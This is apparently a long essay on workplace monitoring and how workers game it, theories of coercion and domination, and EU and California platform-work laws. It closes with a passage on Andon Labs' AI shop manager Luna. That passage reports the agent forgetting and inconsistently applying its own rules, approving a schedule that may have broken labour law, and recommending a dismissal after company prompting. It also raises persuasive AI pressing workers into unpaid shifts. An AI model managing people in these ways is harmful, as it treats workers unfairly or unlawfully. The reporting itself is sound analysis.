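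Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, tested whether people react worse to being monitored by software than by a person. In two of their four experiments, students thought up theme-park ideas over Zoom while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" supposedly monitored them. The feed was a Zoom account the researchers had created. After three minutes, all the students received a message that they weren't producing enough ideas. They then worked alone on a second task.

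| Experiment | Ideas under human monitoring | Ideas under "AI" monitoring | Criticised human monitoring | Criticised "AI" monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 157 students | 8.4 | 6.1 | 7% | 31% |
| Second, 117 students | 7.7 | 6.2 | 0% | 12% |

The second experiment made the two conditions more alike, for example by delivering both messages in writing, and the gap in ideas narrowed from 27% to 20%. Everyone in these experiments was monitored in some way, so the results can't show whether monitoring is worse than no monitoring. The students also had no score to game. In a separate study, 107 people recalled times when software and a person had monitored them. Their average rating of how much they had wanted to resist, including by trying to "game" the system or person, was 3.5 out of 7 for software and 2.9 for people.

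Schlund and Zitek suspect that people expect software to misinterpret their behaviour because it can't take context into account. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) also argue, from a three-wave survey of 435 European crowdworkers, that this loss of context shapes how workers respond.

The purpose of the monitoring may matter more than who does it. In the last of Schlund and Zitek's experiments, 814 people imagined working in a call centre that analysed some of their calls. When the aim was to evaluate them, their average intention to quit was 5.20 out of 7 under an algorithm and 4.92 under a person, a difference that could be due to chance. When the aim was to give them feedback to help them develop, the averages were 4.34 and 4.55. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) similarly argue that people may accept tracking more readily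 if it gives them information and no human is watching. Participants in the experiment could take for granted that the feedback would not be used for discipline, but a real call centre would have to keep that promise.

A more recent experiment, *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025), found no such harm from software. Its 244 participants, nearly all students, earned money by moving sliders on a screen to exact positions. In some rounds, they earned nothing unless they placed a minimum number correctly. When a human partner chose to impose the minimum, workers placed about 2.4 more sliders than workers without one (the average was roughly 28). When an algorithm imposed it, output hardly changed.

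Workers facing a minimum did equally well under the human and the algorithm, so the gap doesn't mean that people worked harder for a human. It arose because workers without a minimum did slightly better under the algorithm, and that difference was only marginally significant. The stricter minimum of 26 sliders produced no clear improvement over a minimum of four. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling also cite three meta-analyses that found no consistent improvement in performance from automated monitoring, though they did find an effect on stress.

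### A curtain around the production line

Monitoring can also discourage workers from using better methods. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a Chinese phone factory where managers could see across the whole floor. He placed students on the production lines as ordinary workers, and only three senior people at the factory knew who they were. Workers knew how to deal with a broken tool or a bottleneck by departing from the official instructions. They hid these methods from managers because anyone caught using them would be blamed for the original problem.

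After one worker remarked that they could be much more productive behind a curtain, Bernstein tested the idea. The factory had 16 lines making nearly identical mobile data cards, each with a day and a night shift. He randomly chose two lines, or four of the 32 line-shifts, and had curtains hung around them for five months. Their output rose 11%, from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while output on the other lines stayed at about 218. In a more detailed hour-by-hour analysis, the gain was about 15 units, or 7%.

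Bernstein checked whether people were working harder just because they knew they were in an experiment. The night shift thought the curtain was there for something the day shift was doing, yet its output rose even more. But only two lines were behind curtains, so something unusual about one of them could still have affected the result.

Workers attributed the improvement about equally to being able to adjust the work when something went wrong, try out ideas before explaining them to managers, and avoid interruptions. They also learned to do each other's jobs and moved to wherever work was piling up. Before the curtain, a student on one line saw workers wait two hours for the right engineer to approve a fix.

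With the curtain up, managers still had hourly figures for output and quality, and engineers still came when a line stopped. The experiment therefore supports measuring results while giving workers some privacy in how they achieve them, but it offers little evidence about removing measurement altogether. An Amazon stower who scans ten copies of a book in a row is in a similar position. If the stock count is right, closer monitoring of each scan might only slow him down.

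### Why the results differ

The studies are easier to reconcile if we look at what each system monitored. Restaurant Guard monitored for theft, which the restaurants wanted to stop for its own sake. The truckers' devices recorded hours, a proxy for tiredness, which is only one cause of crashes. Managers in the phone factory could see whether workers followed the official method, but a different method was sometimes better. Requiring a handover code checks something close to the result a platform's operators want, unlike counting mouse movements.

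Workers' acceptance of the goal probably matters too, but it isn't enough. Hand-washing declined even though few nurses would dispute that clean hands protect patients. Acceptance may matter more for gaming, because a worker who thinks a measure is pointless or unfair has less reason not to game it. The effect of fair treatment in Thiel and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this.

The consequences of being flagged by the software could also explain some of the differences. The factory workers expected blame and hid their methods, while workers in the hypothetical call centre were more willing to stay if the monitoring led to feedback. But penalties clearly work in some cases, since truckers broke the hours rules less often when enforcement became stricter. These explanations come from comparing very different workplaces, and none of the studies jointly varied the target of monitoring,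 workers' acceptance of it and its consequences.

### When a platform hides its formula

Secrecy avoids some of the drawbacks of closer monitoring, because the employer doesn't have to collect more data. Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, studied a freelancing platform that tried secrecy. Nearly every freelancer had close to five stars, partly because the ratings were easy to game, so the ratings didn't help customers choose. The platform replaced them with a score based on a hidden formula.

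Rahman writes in the Marxist Sociology Blog's *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021) that even the most successful freelancers couldn't work out how the new score was calculated. Some saw their score fall after a project that had apparently gone well, and freelancers had no way to appeal. When they thought they had discovered a rule, they had trouble confirming it because the formula might have changed or worked differently for a colleague.

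The secrecy probably made the score harder to game directly, but it also caused the platform new problems. Freelancers who depended on the site for work and whose scores had fallen tried to persuade customers to deal with them off the site. They risked suspension, and the platform earned nothing from those deals. Freelancers who depended on it less looked for work on other sites. Rahman did not measure gaming before and after the change, so his study can't show whether the platform gained overall.

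Hiding the formula also made it harder for freelancers to improve honestly. One compared this to getting a class grade without knowing the criteria, and asked "how are you supposed to improve?" A freelancer who doesn't know whether customers care more about speed or polish may improve the wrong one.

Some employers hide the monitoring itself. In *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, Lansing (2026) describes a report that drew on the experiences of 25 California workers and found that employers often use monitoring software without workers' knowledge. Covert monitoring may catch people who game a measure, but it can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it.

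### What to publish and what to withhold

The main argument for secrecy also rests on Bambauer and Zarsky's point that measures are only proxies, while Cofone and Strandburg doubt that people can often game a rule just by knowing it. Both can be right, because some of the things an employer can disclose are much more useful for gaming than others.

| What a delivery platform could publish | How it helps someone game the system | How it helps an honest courier |
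|---|---|---|
| Purpose: meals should arrive hot and on time | Hardly at all | Shows what good work is |
| Inputs: the score uses lateness and cancelled orders | Shows which records to change | Lets the courier check those records for mistakes |
| Weights: a cancelled order counts twice as much as a late one | Shows which record is most worth changing | Helps the courier choose when one of the two is unavoidable |
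| Detection threshold: software flags detours of more than 3 km | Shows how much cheating is safe | Shows when to keep proof of a closed road |

In the Kenyan phone-use experiment, telling people the whole formula rather than just its purpose made payments less accurate. Secrecy therefore protected the measure, but it made much less difference under the rule designed to resist gaming.

The case for secrecy is strongest for detection thresholds. Suppose a driver earns $1 for every unnecessary kilometre, and the software flags detours of more than 3 km. A driver who knows this can safely add slightly less than 3 km to a trip, however severe the penalty. Now suppose the driver knows only that the limit is somewhere between 0 and 6 km, with every value equally likely. Each extra kilometre earns $1 but adds one-sixth to the probability of a flag, so any penalty above $6 makes cheating unprofitable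 on average.

The secret limit also affects honest drivers. A driver who needs a 2 km detour to avoid roadworks would expect a one-in-three chance of a flag, and might keep the passenger waiting in traffic instead. The platform could reduce this problem without revealing the limit by publishing acceptable reasons for a detour and letting drivers report one from the road.

The same argument doesn't justify hiding the standards for ordinary good work. If DoorDash hid its minimum completion rate, couriers couldn't tell whether one more cancellation would get their account deactivated.

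### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares monitoring or secrecy with the alternatives that critics of enforcement prefer. A delivery platform could make that comparison by randomly assigning some cities to stricter location checks, some to better pay for unpopular orders, and others to rules negotiated with couriers. It could also publish the formula in half of the cities in each group. The experiment would need to last longer than a few months, since the hospital results changed over years.

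The platform would also need to measure gaming separately from the checks it was testing. For example, researchers could verify a random sample of deliveries with customers and restaurants, and never use the results for discipline. Counting flags would not be enough, because the number could fall either because fewer couriers were gaming the system or because they were hiding it better.

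## When does a response to gaming become coercion?

An experiment like that could show which response reduces gaming most, but not whether an employer may use it. Critics call many platform penalties coercive, while platforms say they are only enforcing a contract. Philosophers have long argued about the difference, and some common responses to gaming count as coercion under some of their definitions but not others.

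### Worse off than what?

In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, Robert Nozick analysed coercion as a successful threat. One person tells another that refusing will have a bad consequence, and the other gives in at least partly to avoid it. An offer also attaches a consequence to a choice, so Nozick distinguished the two by comparing the consequence with the normal or expected course of events. A threat makes someone worse off than that baseline if they refuse, while an offer makes them better off if they accept.

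"Expected" can mean predicted or morally required. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat the slave. Nozick thought that when the two baselines conflict, we should use the one the recipient would prefer, which makes this a threat.

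In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer used what the person is owed as his only baseline for judging a proposal. He argued that a proposal is coercive if it is wrong to make and the person has no reasonable alternative to giving in. It is usually wrong because refusing would leave the person worse off than they have a right to be.

Suppose a platform has always given its longest-serving couriers first choice of Friday evening shifts, without ever promising to. It now says they will lose that priority if they decline more than one order in ten. For Nozick this is a threat, because the couriers would normally have kept their priority. For Wertheimer it is a threat only if they had some right to it, perhaps because they had turned down other work, relying on the custom to continue.

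The accounts can also agree. Suppose a platform has never paid for waiting time, though the law requires it to, and now offers that pay to couriers who stop declining orders. Wertheimer would call this a threat to keep withholding money the couriers are owed. Nozick would too, because the couriers would prefer the baseline on which they are paid.

### Influence without a threat

*Online Manipulation* (Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. A person coerced into handing a robber their wallet knows exactly what is happening and may be reasoning perfectly well. But a courier who stays online because the app shows they are $6 short of a "goal" the software has just generated may not notice that anyone is influencing them.

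Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), describes domination as being subject to another's power to interfere in one's choices at will, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten, but has to live with the possibility. *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy* (2022), by James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad, applies the idea to ride-hailing and food delivery, and argues that algorithms can help a company's owners and managers dominate its workers. The power belongs to the people who control the software that carries out the decisions.

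On this view, a platform can dominate a courier it has never warned if it could cut their pay or close their account tomorrow without having to justify it. Pettit argues that power stops being arbitrary when rules limit it and the people subject to it can effectively contest its use, so employment need not be domination even though every manager has some discretion. Being able to appeal therefore matters even to couriers who never do so.

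### Five responses to suspected gaming

If a platform's software flags a courier for possible gaming, the platform could warn them, send them fewer good jobs, lower their pay to the least they are likely to accept, test them secretly or close their account.

| Response | Coercion, for Nozick | Coercion, for Wertheimer | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Yes, if the courier complies to avoid the penalty | Only if the penalty would be wrongful and the courier has no reasonable alternative | Only if the warning misleads |
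| Withholding good jobs | Possible, if the platform announces it and the courier would normally get those jobs | Possible, if the courier is owed those jobs | Possible, if the platform conceals it to steer the courier |
| Pay tuned to desperation | Possible, if the offer is below the courier's usual pay | Possible, if the courier is owed more | Partly, because it is hidden and targets a weakness |
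| Hidden test | No | No | Possible, if the test tempts the courier to cheat |
| Deactivation | The threat can coerce, but carrying it out is a punishment | The same, if the threat is wrongful | No |

The table omits domination because it depends on the relationship between platform and worker, not on any single response. A warning from a platform that must follow published rules and answer to an independent appeal body is very different from the same warning from one that can rewrite its rules overnight.

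Nozick's and Wertheimer's theories of coercion disagree most often about warnings. A platform might tell a courier, "Stop marking undelivered meals as delivered, or we will close your account." On Nozick's theory this is a threat, and a courier who stops because of it has been coerced. That doesn't make the warning wrong, since the state also coerces people when it deters theft with prison. Wertheimer wouldn't call it coercion, because nobody has a right to keep an account while falsifying deliveries. A bluff is worse on either theory, because a platform that claims to have proof when it has only a weak flag is trying to influence the courier with a false belief.

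If the baseline for telling a threat from an offer is what normally happens, a platform that withholds good jobs can turn a threat into an offer just by waiting. Suppose 100 couriers earn an average of $100 a day from the same pool of orders. The platform then gives priority to the 50 who rarely decline, and their average rises to $110. If the pool doesn't grow, the average for the other 50 falls to $90. To them, the scheme is a threat to take away $10 a day. A year later, $90 is normal for couriers without priority, and the same scheme looks like an offer of $20 more.

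Wertheimer's baseline doesn't drift in this way, but it requires someone to decide what share of the good orders each courier is owed, which the contract probably doesn't specify. Some cases are easier. In research from a dozen countries cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. A platform has no right to demand that someone take an unsafe ride, so penalising a refusal is wrong whatever drivers normally earn. In 2020 a court in Bologna similarly ruled against Deliveroo because its system reduced workers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike.

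A platform might respond to collective refusals such as #DeclineNow by paying couriers less when they need money more. If it can predict which couriers need money today, it can send the low-paying orders straight to them, and everyone else's refusals lose their effect. Suppose a delivery costs a courier $3 in fuel and time and usually pays $7, but the platform offers $4 to a courier who has accepted every order since their rent fell due. The courier gains $1 by accepting, so the proposal looks like an offer. But they would normally have been offered $7, so on Nozick's account the proposal may include a threat to withhold the usual job. If the platform has always set this courier's pay according to need, there is no usual $7 job to withhold, so the proposal doesn't include that threat.

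Wertheimer argued in a later book, *Exploitation* (1996), that a deal can be voluntary and benefit both sides yet still be unfair. Exploitation seems to fit the $4 order better than coercion does. Manipulation fits only partly, because the courier's weakness is a lack of money rather than a mistake in reasoning, and $4 is better than nothing. The legal scholar Veena Dubal objects to this kind of pay on other grounds in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), which describes workers receiving different pay for similar work under formulas they can't see.

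A hidden test can't coerce a courier who doesn't know about it. A platform might place a fake order to see whether the courier marks it delivered without bringing the food, much as shops use mystery shoppers. Such a test only observes what the courier would have done anyway. A test with an expensive meal and no handover code is harder to defend, because it might tempt someone who would never have stolen an ordinary order. The courier also spends time and fuel on a fake order, so the platform should at least pay for the trip. If the platform announces that some orders are tests, without saying which, it is warning every courier.

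Deactivating a courier's account comes too late to change what the courier does on it, but it makes the warnings credible. Whether deactivation is called coercive matters less than whether the accusation was true and whether anyone seriously checked it. In the Dutch Uber cases, the appeal court found that the company's checks were little more than symbolic.

### Why dependence on the income matters

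Suppose two couriers each earn $900 a week from the platform and receive the same warning. One could earn $800 on another app, so losing the account would cost $100 a week. The other could find no other work and would lose all $900. Only the second clearly meets Wertheimer's condition of having no reasonable alternative.

But in his view, dependence alone doesn't make a threat coercive, because the proposal must also be wrongful. A platform may forbid both couriers to lend their accounts to unlicensed drivers, however badly one of them needs the work. Dependence matters more when the demand is doubtful. A courier who can't leave may give in to pressure to take unsafe rides that a courier who can easily leave could ignore.

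In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett gives three conditions for domination, which are dependence, unequal power, and the ability to use that power arbitrarily. Making it easier for workers to leave a platform reduces their dependence, and therefore domination, even if the platform's rules stay the same. A courier who could take years of good ratings to a competitor would have less to fear from any one company. A week's notice or pay during an appeal would also help.

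A similar concern arises when employers want more data to detect gaming. *AB 1883* (April 2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, argued that people should not have to trade their privacy for the chance of a job. A worker who badly needs the income may agree to almost any monitoring, so their consent doesn't show that the monitoring is acceptable.

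Platforms can reply, often correctly, that they didn't cause the courier's poverty and that a job with strict rules is better than no job. But platforms can also make couriers more dependent on them, for example by preventing them from taking their ratings to competitors or by giving the best work to those who spend most of their hours on one app.

### Every contract contains threats

Employers can argue more broadly that if every threat were wrongful coercion, workers couldn't bargain either. A contract is enforceable only because breaking it has consequences, such as eviction for a tenant who doesn't pay. Workers make threats too. A worker can threaten to quit unless their wages go up, and #DeclineNow was a threat to leave orders undelivered unless DoorDash paid at least $7.

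The reply succeeds against anyone who objects to threats as such. But the economist and lawyer Robert Hale had already accepted that ordinary bargaining is full of coercion in a 1923 article, *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*. The law protects an owner's right to withhold property, so people without property have to work on some owner's terms to eat. Since workers and employers can both apply pressure, Hale thought the real issue was how the law distributes that power between them. On this view, employers can't defend a penalty just by pointing out that contracts always contain penalties.

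The employer has a better defence on Wertheimer's account, because a contract can define part of what each side is owed. A courier who knowingly agreed to report deliveries truthfully has little ground to complain about a penalty for lying. The defence is weaker if the rule was vague, or if the platform changed it after the courier came to depend on the work.

An employer can also misuse a power it really has. A platform may be entitled to end a contract at a month's notice, but it would be wrong to threaten a courier with that notice unless they withdraw a safety complaint. Blackmail is similar, because someone can have the right to reveal a secret but no right to demand money for keeping it. Whether a threat is coercive therefore depends on its purpose as well as on what the contract allows.

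### What EU law requires of platforms

Most new laws on algorithmic management restrict what employers can do with data and give workers ways to challenge decisions, but don't define coercion. The broadest is the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

Several of its data rules limit how platforms can look for gaming. A platform may not collect personal data about people while they are neither working nor offering to work, so if drivers in an EU airport car park logged off together, it could hardly track their phones to see whether they were still there. It may not process private conversations between workers, which would include the group chats where they share tricks. It also may not use personal data to predict whether someone will exercise rights such as collective action. Software that identified likely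 strikers so that the platform could send them less work would break this rule.

The directive also bans processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state. It doesn't list financial need, so it doesn't directly prohibit basing pay on how badly a worker needs money. But platforms must disclose the main parameters, and their relative importance, behind automated decisions, including decisions that set the price of a job. A platform that used a courier's record of accepting low offers as a main parameter would have to disclose it. Platforms must also tell people that automated monitoring exists, what it covers and what it is for, which probably rules out fully secret tests but not surprise ones.

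Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. The staff who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Workers have a right to an explanation of any decision that significantly affects them, if an automated system made or supported it. This right is broader than the one in the Dutch Uber ruling, which covered only fully automated decisions. It should also cover a courier who wants to know why they stopped getting good orders.

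A platform that closes an account has to give written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform has to correct it within two weeks of the original decision. The last two deadlines can conflict. If a courier takes a week to ask for a review, the reply might come a week after the platform should already have corrected its mistake.

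The directive's ban on using software in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers covers only those with an employment relationship. Its rights to an explanation and review don't apply to anyone who counts as a business user under a separate EU regulation on online intermediaries, which could exclude some self-employed workers who sell services directly to consumers. But the directive also requires countries to presume that someone is an employee if the facts show direction and control, and the platform then has to prove otherwise.

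The European Union also tackles dependence and domination more directly than most governments. Workers can take their ratings with them when they leave a platform, although competitors don't have to honour them. Platforms must give workers a private channel to talk to one another and may not monitor it. They must also consult workers' representatives before making substantial changes to their automated systems.

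### Four countries on time

EU countries had to put all this into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four did, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). Haász (2026), drawing on the same reporting, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Simet and Bacciarelli, in a piece published the day before the deadline, counted three, leaving out Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status.

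The delay matters because a directive generally binds governments, not companies. Germany had not published a draft law by 1 December. Until German law includes the directive, a courier there usually can't enforce it against a platform, though existing data protection law still applies. On deadline day, the European Commission urged countries to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Countries that fail to do so may face fines. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay in adopting a directive on whistle-blowers.

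Stawiska reports that unions also fear some countries will use the new legislation to weaken existing worker protections. The directive doesn't allow countries to use it as a reason to do this, but workers may have to go to court to enforce that.

### Emotion recognition and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to ordinary employers as well as platforms. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, an employer may not use such a system with a camera to judge whether a worker with a low score looks bored or guilty. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing pattern. It does not cover software that looks for frustration in the wording of a worker's messages, though the Platform Work Directive would forbid platforms from using such software.

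The Act also bans AI that exploits someone's vulnerability, including one caused by their economic situation, if it materially distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This could apply to software that sets workers' pay by how desperate they are. However, a platform could argue that a courier who accepts a $4 order because they need the money is making a rational choice, so the software hasn't distorted their behaviour. It could also deny that one low-paying order causes significant harm, though hundreds of them might. Some AI developers also have their own rules against manipulation.

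The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to promote or dismiss people, allocate tasks based on their behaviour, or monitor their performance. High-risk systems need risk controls, records and human oversight, and employers must tell workers before using them. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

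### Amazon's scanners in France

The French data protection regulator, CNIL, has already used an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, to restrict warehouse scores. In December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million. It objected to three measures that Amazon calculated from workers' scanners. One flagged any item stowed less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The other two recorded gaps in scanning, one for gaps of one to ten minutes and the other for gaps of ten minutes or more.

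Amazon called the first measure "Stow Machine Gun" and used it to find scans so fast that the worker might have made a mistake. It could also have flagged the American stower who scanned ten copies of a book in a row before shelving them. CNIL accepted that Amazon needed scanner data to run its warehouses, but not that it needed such detailed measures of each worker. Workers might have had to justify even very short interruptions. CNIL also thought it excessive to keep every worker's data and statistics for 31 days.

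Amazon disputed the findings and said it might appeal, and courts can overrule the regulator's reading of the law. CNIL considered the data collection itself intrusive, whether or not anyone received a warning, because workers knew that someone could ask about any missing minute.

### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four laws on AI at work on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). SB 947 deals with automated discipline, and AB 1883 with surveillance.

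SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must discard the result if that person finds it inaccurate or misleading. The employee receives a written notice and can ask for a description of the data the system used. Employers who break the law face a $500 penalty per violation.

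The definition of an automated system is broad. CDF Labor Law's guide for employers, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), says the definition isn't limited to tools sold as AI, so it may well cover a program that turns gaps between scans into a score. Other parts of the bill became much narrower over the summer. The table compares the final law with the June draft, as summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026).

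| | June draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has rights | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions | Discipline, termination and deactivation | Discipline and termination |
| Human check | An independent investigation | Corroboration, which may use the system's own data |
| Access to data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
| Predicting behaviour | Banned for any employment decision | Banned only if the employer predicts and punishes the exercise of legal rights |

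The first change probably excludes most of the state's app-based drivers and couriers, because Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure, lets platforms treat them as contractors. The law therefore does little for many of the workers most likely to have their accounts closed by software.

The third change weakens the human check. A manager could confirm a false idle-time record by looking at the same scanner log that produced it. The law doesn't require evidence from a separate source, such as a maintenance record showing the conveyor had stopped. It also doesn't define "primarily", so an employer could skip the notice by claiming the software was only one factor among several, although the employer would have to prove this if someone brought a case.

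Business groups thought even the narrower law went too far. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to its compliance costs and penalties. According to the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), it regulates "low-risk applications" and exposes employers to legal risk. Newsom had vetoed a broader version, SB 7, in 2025, partly because he considered its notification rules "unfocused," according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

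The cost objection has some merit for small employers, who may have to find out whether their scheduling or payroll software counts as an automated system. But an employer that already checks the evidence before dismissing someone would need to add little more than a notice. The penalty is also small. If each unchecked decision counts as one violation, an employer that wrongly disciplined 100 people would owe $50,000.

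AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotional states or collect data from their nervous systems. It sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027. The legal briefing *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* gives that as the usual date for new California laws. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) sets a penalty of up to $500 per violation and exempts some aircraft and defence work.

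The Farm Bureau said the bill severely restrained productivity monitoring and let employees sue. Earlier drafts were much broader than the final law. The version history in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that legislators removed limits on facial recognition, a ban on identifying workers who engage in protected activity, and employees' right to sue. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the final law doesn't ban all workplace surveillance, and it still allows location tracking, time-tracking and keystroke counts.

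It also says employers may use surveillance tools "to ensure safety". A camera that checks whether a driver is falling asleep seems a reasonable use. But an employer could claim the same purpose for software that looks for stress or anger, and the law doesn't specify how strong the connection to safety has to be.

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored both bills, called them part of the country's strongest AI protections for workers, though its president said there was "clearly still work to be done". Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, welcomes the package but says some of the laws are narrow and compromises weakened others. Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members. SB 947 lets an employee question a dismissal,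 but unlike the EU directive, it gives workers no right to be consulted about the software beforehand.

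## What has happened when language models manage people

When scanners and fraud detectors flag honest workers, the workers often have a good explanation that the software can't take in. A manager built on a large language model could read it. If an Amazon worker wrote that the conveyor had stopped, the manager could look for the maintenance record and correct the worker's score without waiting for somebody to enter a code. It could also discuss its decisions with workers and write its own rules.

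But excuses are easy to fake. A courier needs an app to send a false location, whereas anyone can write that the bus broke down. A worker could also keep asking until the manager gives in. Language models can also forget. A model works only from the text in front of it, so an agent that runs for months has to save notes and look them up later, and a rule it never looks up has no effect. Workers are at risk too, because persuasive software might talk them into things such as working an unpaid shift.

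Most of the practical evidence comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses. *Andon Labs*, a page on the website of its investor Y Combinator, describes the company's aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", so the company benefits from publicity about AI bosses. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls the company's San Francisco shop a marketing tool, but thinks it could also be a preview of ordinary businesses.

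### Luna and the late worker

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened that shop, Andon Market, with an agent called Luna as its manager. Luna runs on Anthropic's language model Claude. According to *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026), Luna had $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, and ran the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

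The staff legally worked for Andon Labs, which guaranteed their pay. In a launch statement quoted by blooloop, the company said that nobody's livelihood depended on an AI's judgment alone, but that such guarantees would not be possible to keep as AI managers developed.

Luna wrote an employee handbook that said three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of them, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. If any three of those six fell within 30 days, the handbook required a warning.

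The employee seems to have tested Luna's limits in other ways. Barmann, drawing on Andon Labs' blog post, reports that the employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then reversed its decision, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to "STOP" when they were about to leave the shop unattended.

This may not have been gaming. Someone who sleeps in because they've learned that Luna doesn't penalize lateness is exploiting the software, but an unreliable person would leave the same attendance record. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the employee knew Luna had lost track of the handbook.

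### Who decided on the dismissal

Luna did not act until Andon Labs stepped in. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook but recommended only a warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that a staff member then told Luna the employee had already received warnings. Luna reviewed the history and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the spending and the ignored instructions. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

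People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna thought the news should come in a conversation, so a human had to deliver it.

Andon Labs said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human. But the company had asked Luna a leading question, and prompted it again when the first answer was mild. The company acknowledged in its post that "we had to remind her to act". According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, the company's policy was to intervene only if the AI made an illegal or unethical decision, which probably didn't include tolerating a late employee.

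The review at Andon Labs was a weak safeguard because people at the small company supplied missing evidence and pushed for a stronger penalty, and the same company then approved the result. In the Dutch Uber cases, by contrast, people did too little. An independent check at Andon Labs would have needed someone who had not helped produce the recommendation, and even California's new human-review rule does not require that.

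### Forgetting and forgiving

Andon Labs attributes the delay to the handbook, which "disappeared" from Luna's memory. That can't be the whole explanation, because Luna still preferred a warning after rereading its own rules. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from before the dismissal, Luna said it wouldn't fire anyone lightly and would first work with an employee whose performance had become a problem. A model's description of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one matches what happened.

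Luna was lenient about other things too. Luna and Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, together approved all 26 requests for time off. Seven of those came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the store closed, according to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026). Luna also let an employee work every day in May to save for a car, which may have broken California labour law. It later wrote that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one".

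Mona's problem was more clearly one of memory. In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, a barista complained that Mona did not remember his holiday requests. Workers can't rely on an approved holiday if the system that approved it loses track of the dates.

Forgetting a rule and being lenient about it need different remedies. Software could bring up the attendance rule whenever someone clocks in late, which would deal with forgetting, but a lenient manager would still have to choose to apply it.

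Both faults can also make a later punishment unfair. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna often replied to lateness with "no worries". An employee who hears that repeatedly could reasonably conclude that the boss doesn't mind, just as couriers could when platforms ignored fraud during their early growth. So it matters whether Luna gave a clear warning first, and the accounts conflict. Stan reports months of escalating warnings and extra training. But Andon Labs' earlier review of Luna and Mona counted 27 unexcused late arrivals and no warnings, though it may have covered a different period.

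Luna was lenient about some things and strict about others. RetailWire reports that it tightened the handbook's rules on phones after it observed a worker using one during a slow hour. Yet it had let someone open the shop more than an hour late. Perhaps it responded immediately to the phone because the phone was on camera, while the lateness looked serious only when somebody added up the shifts. If so, discipline under such a manager depends partly on what it happens to detect.

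### What the staff said

One employee told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him, because he had found his former colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more that the shop wasn't making money.

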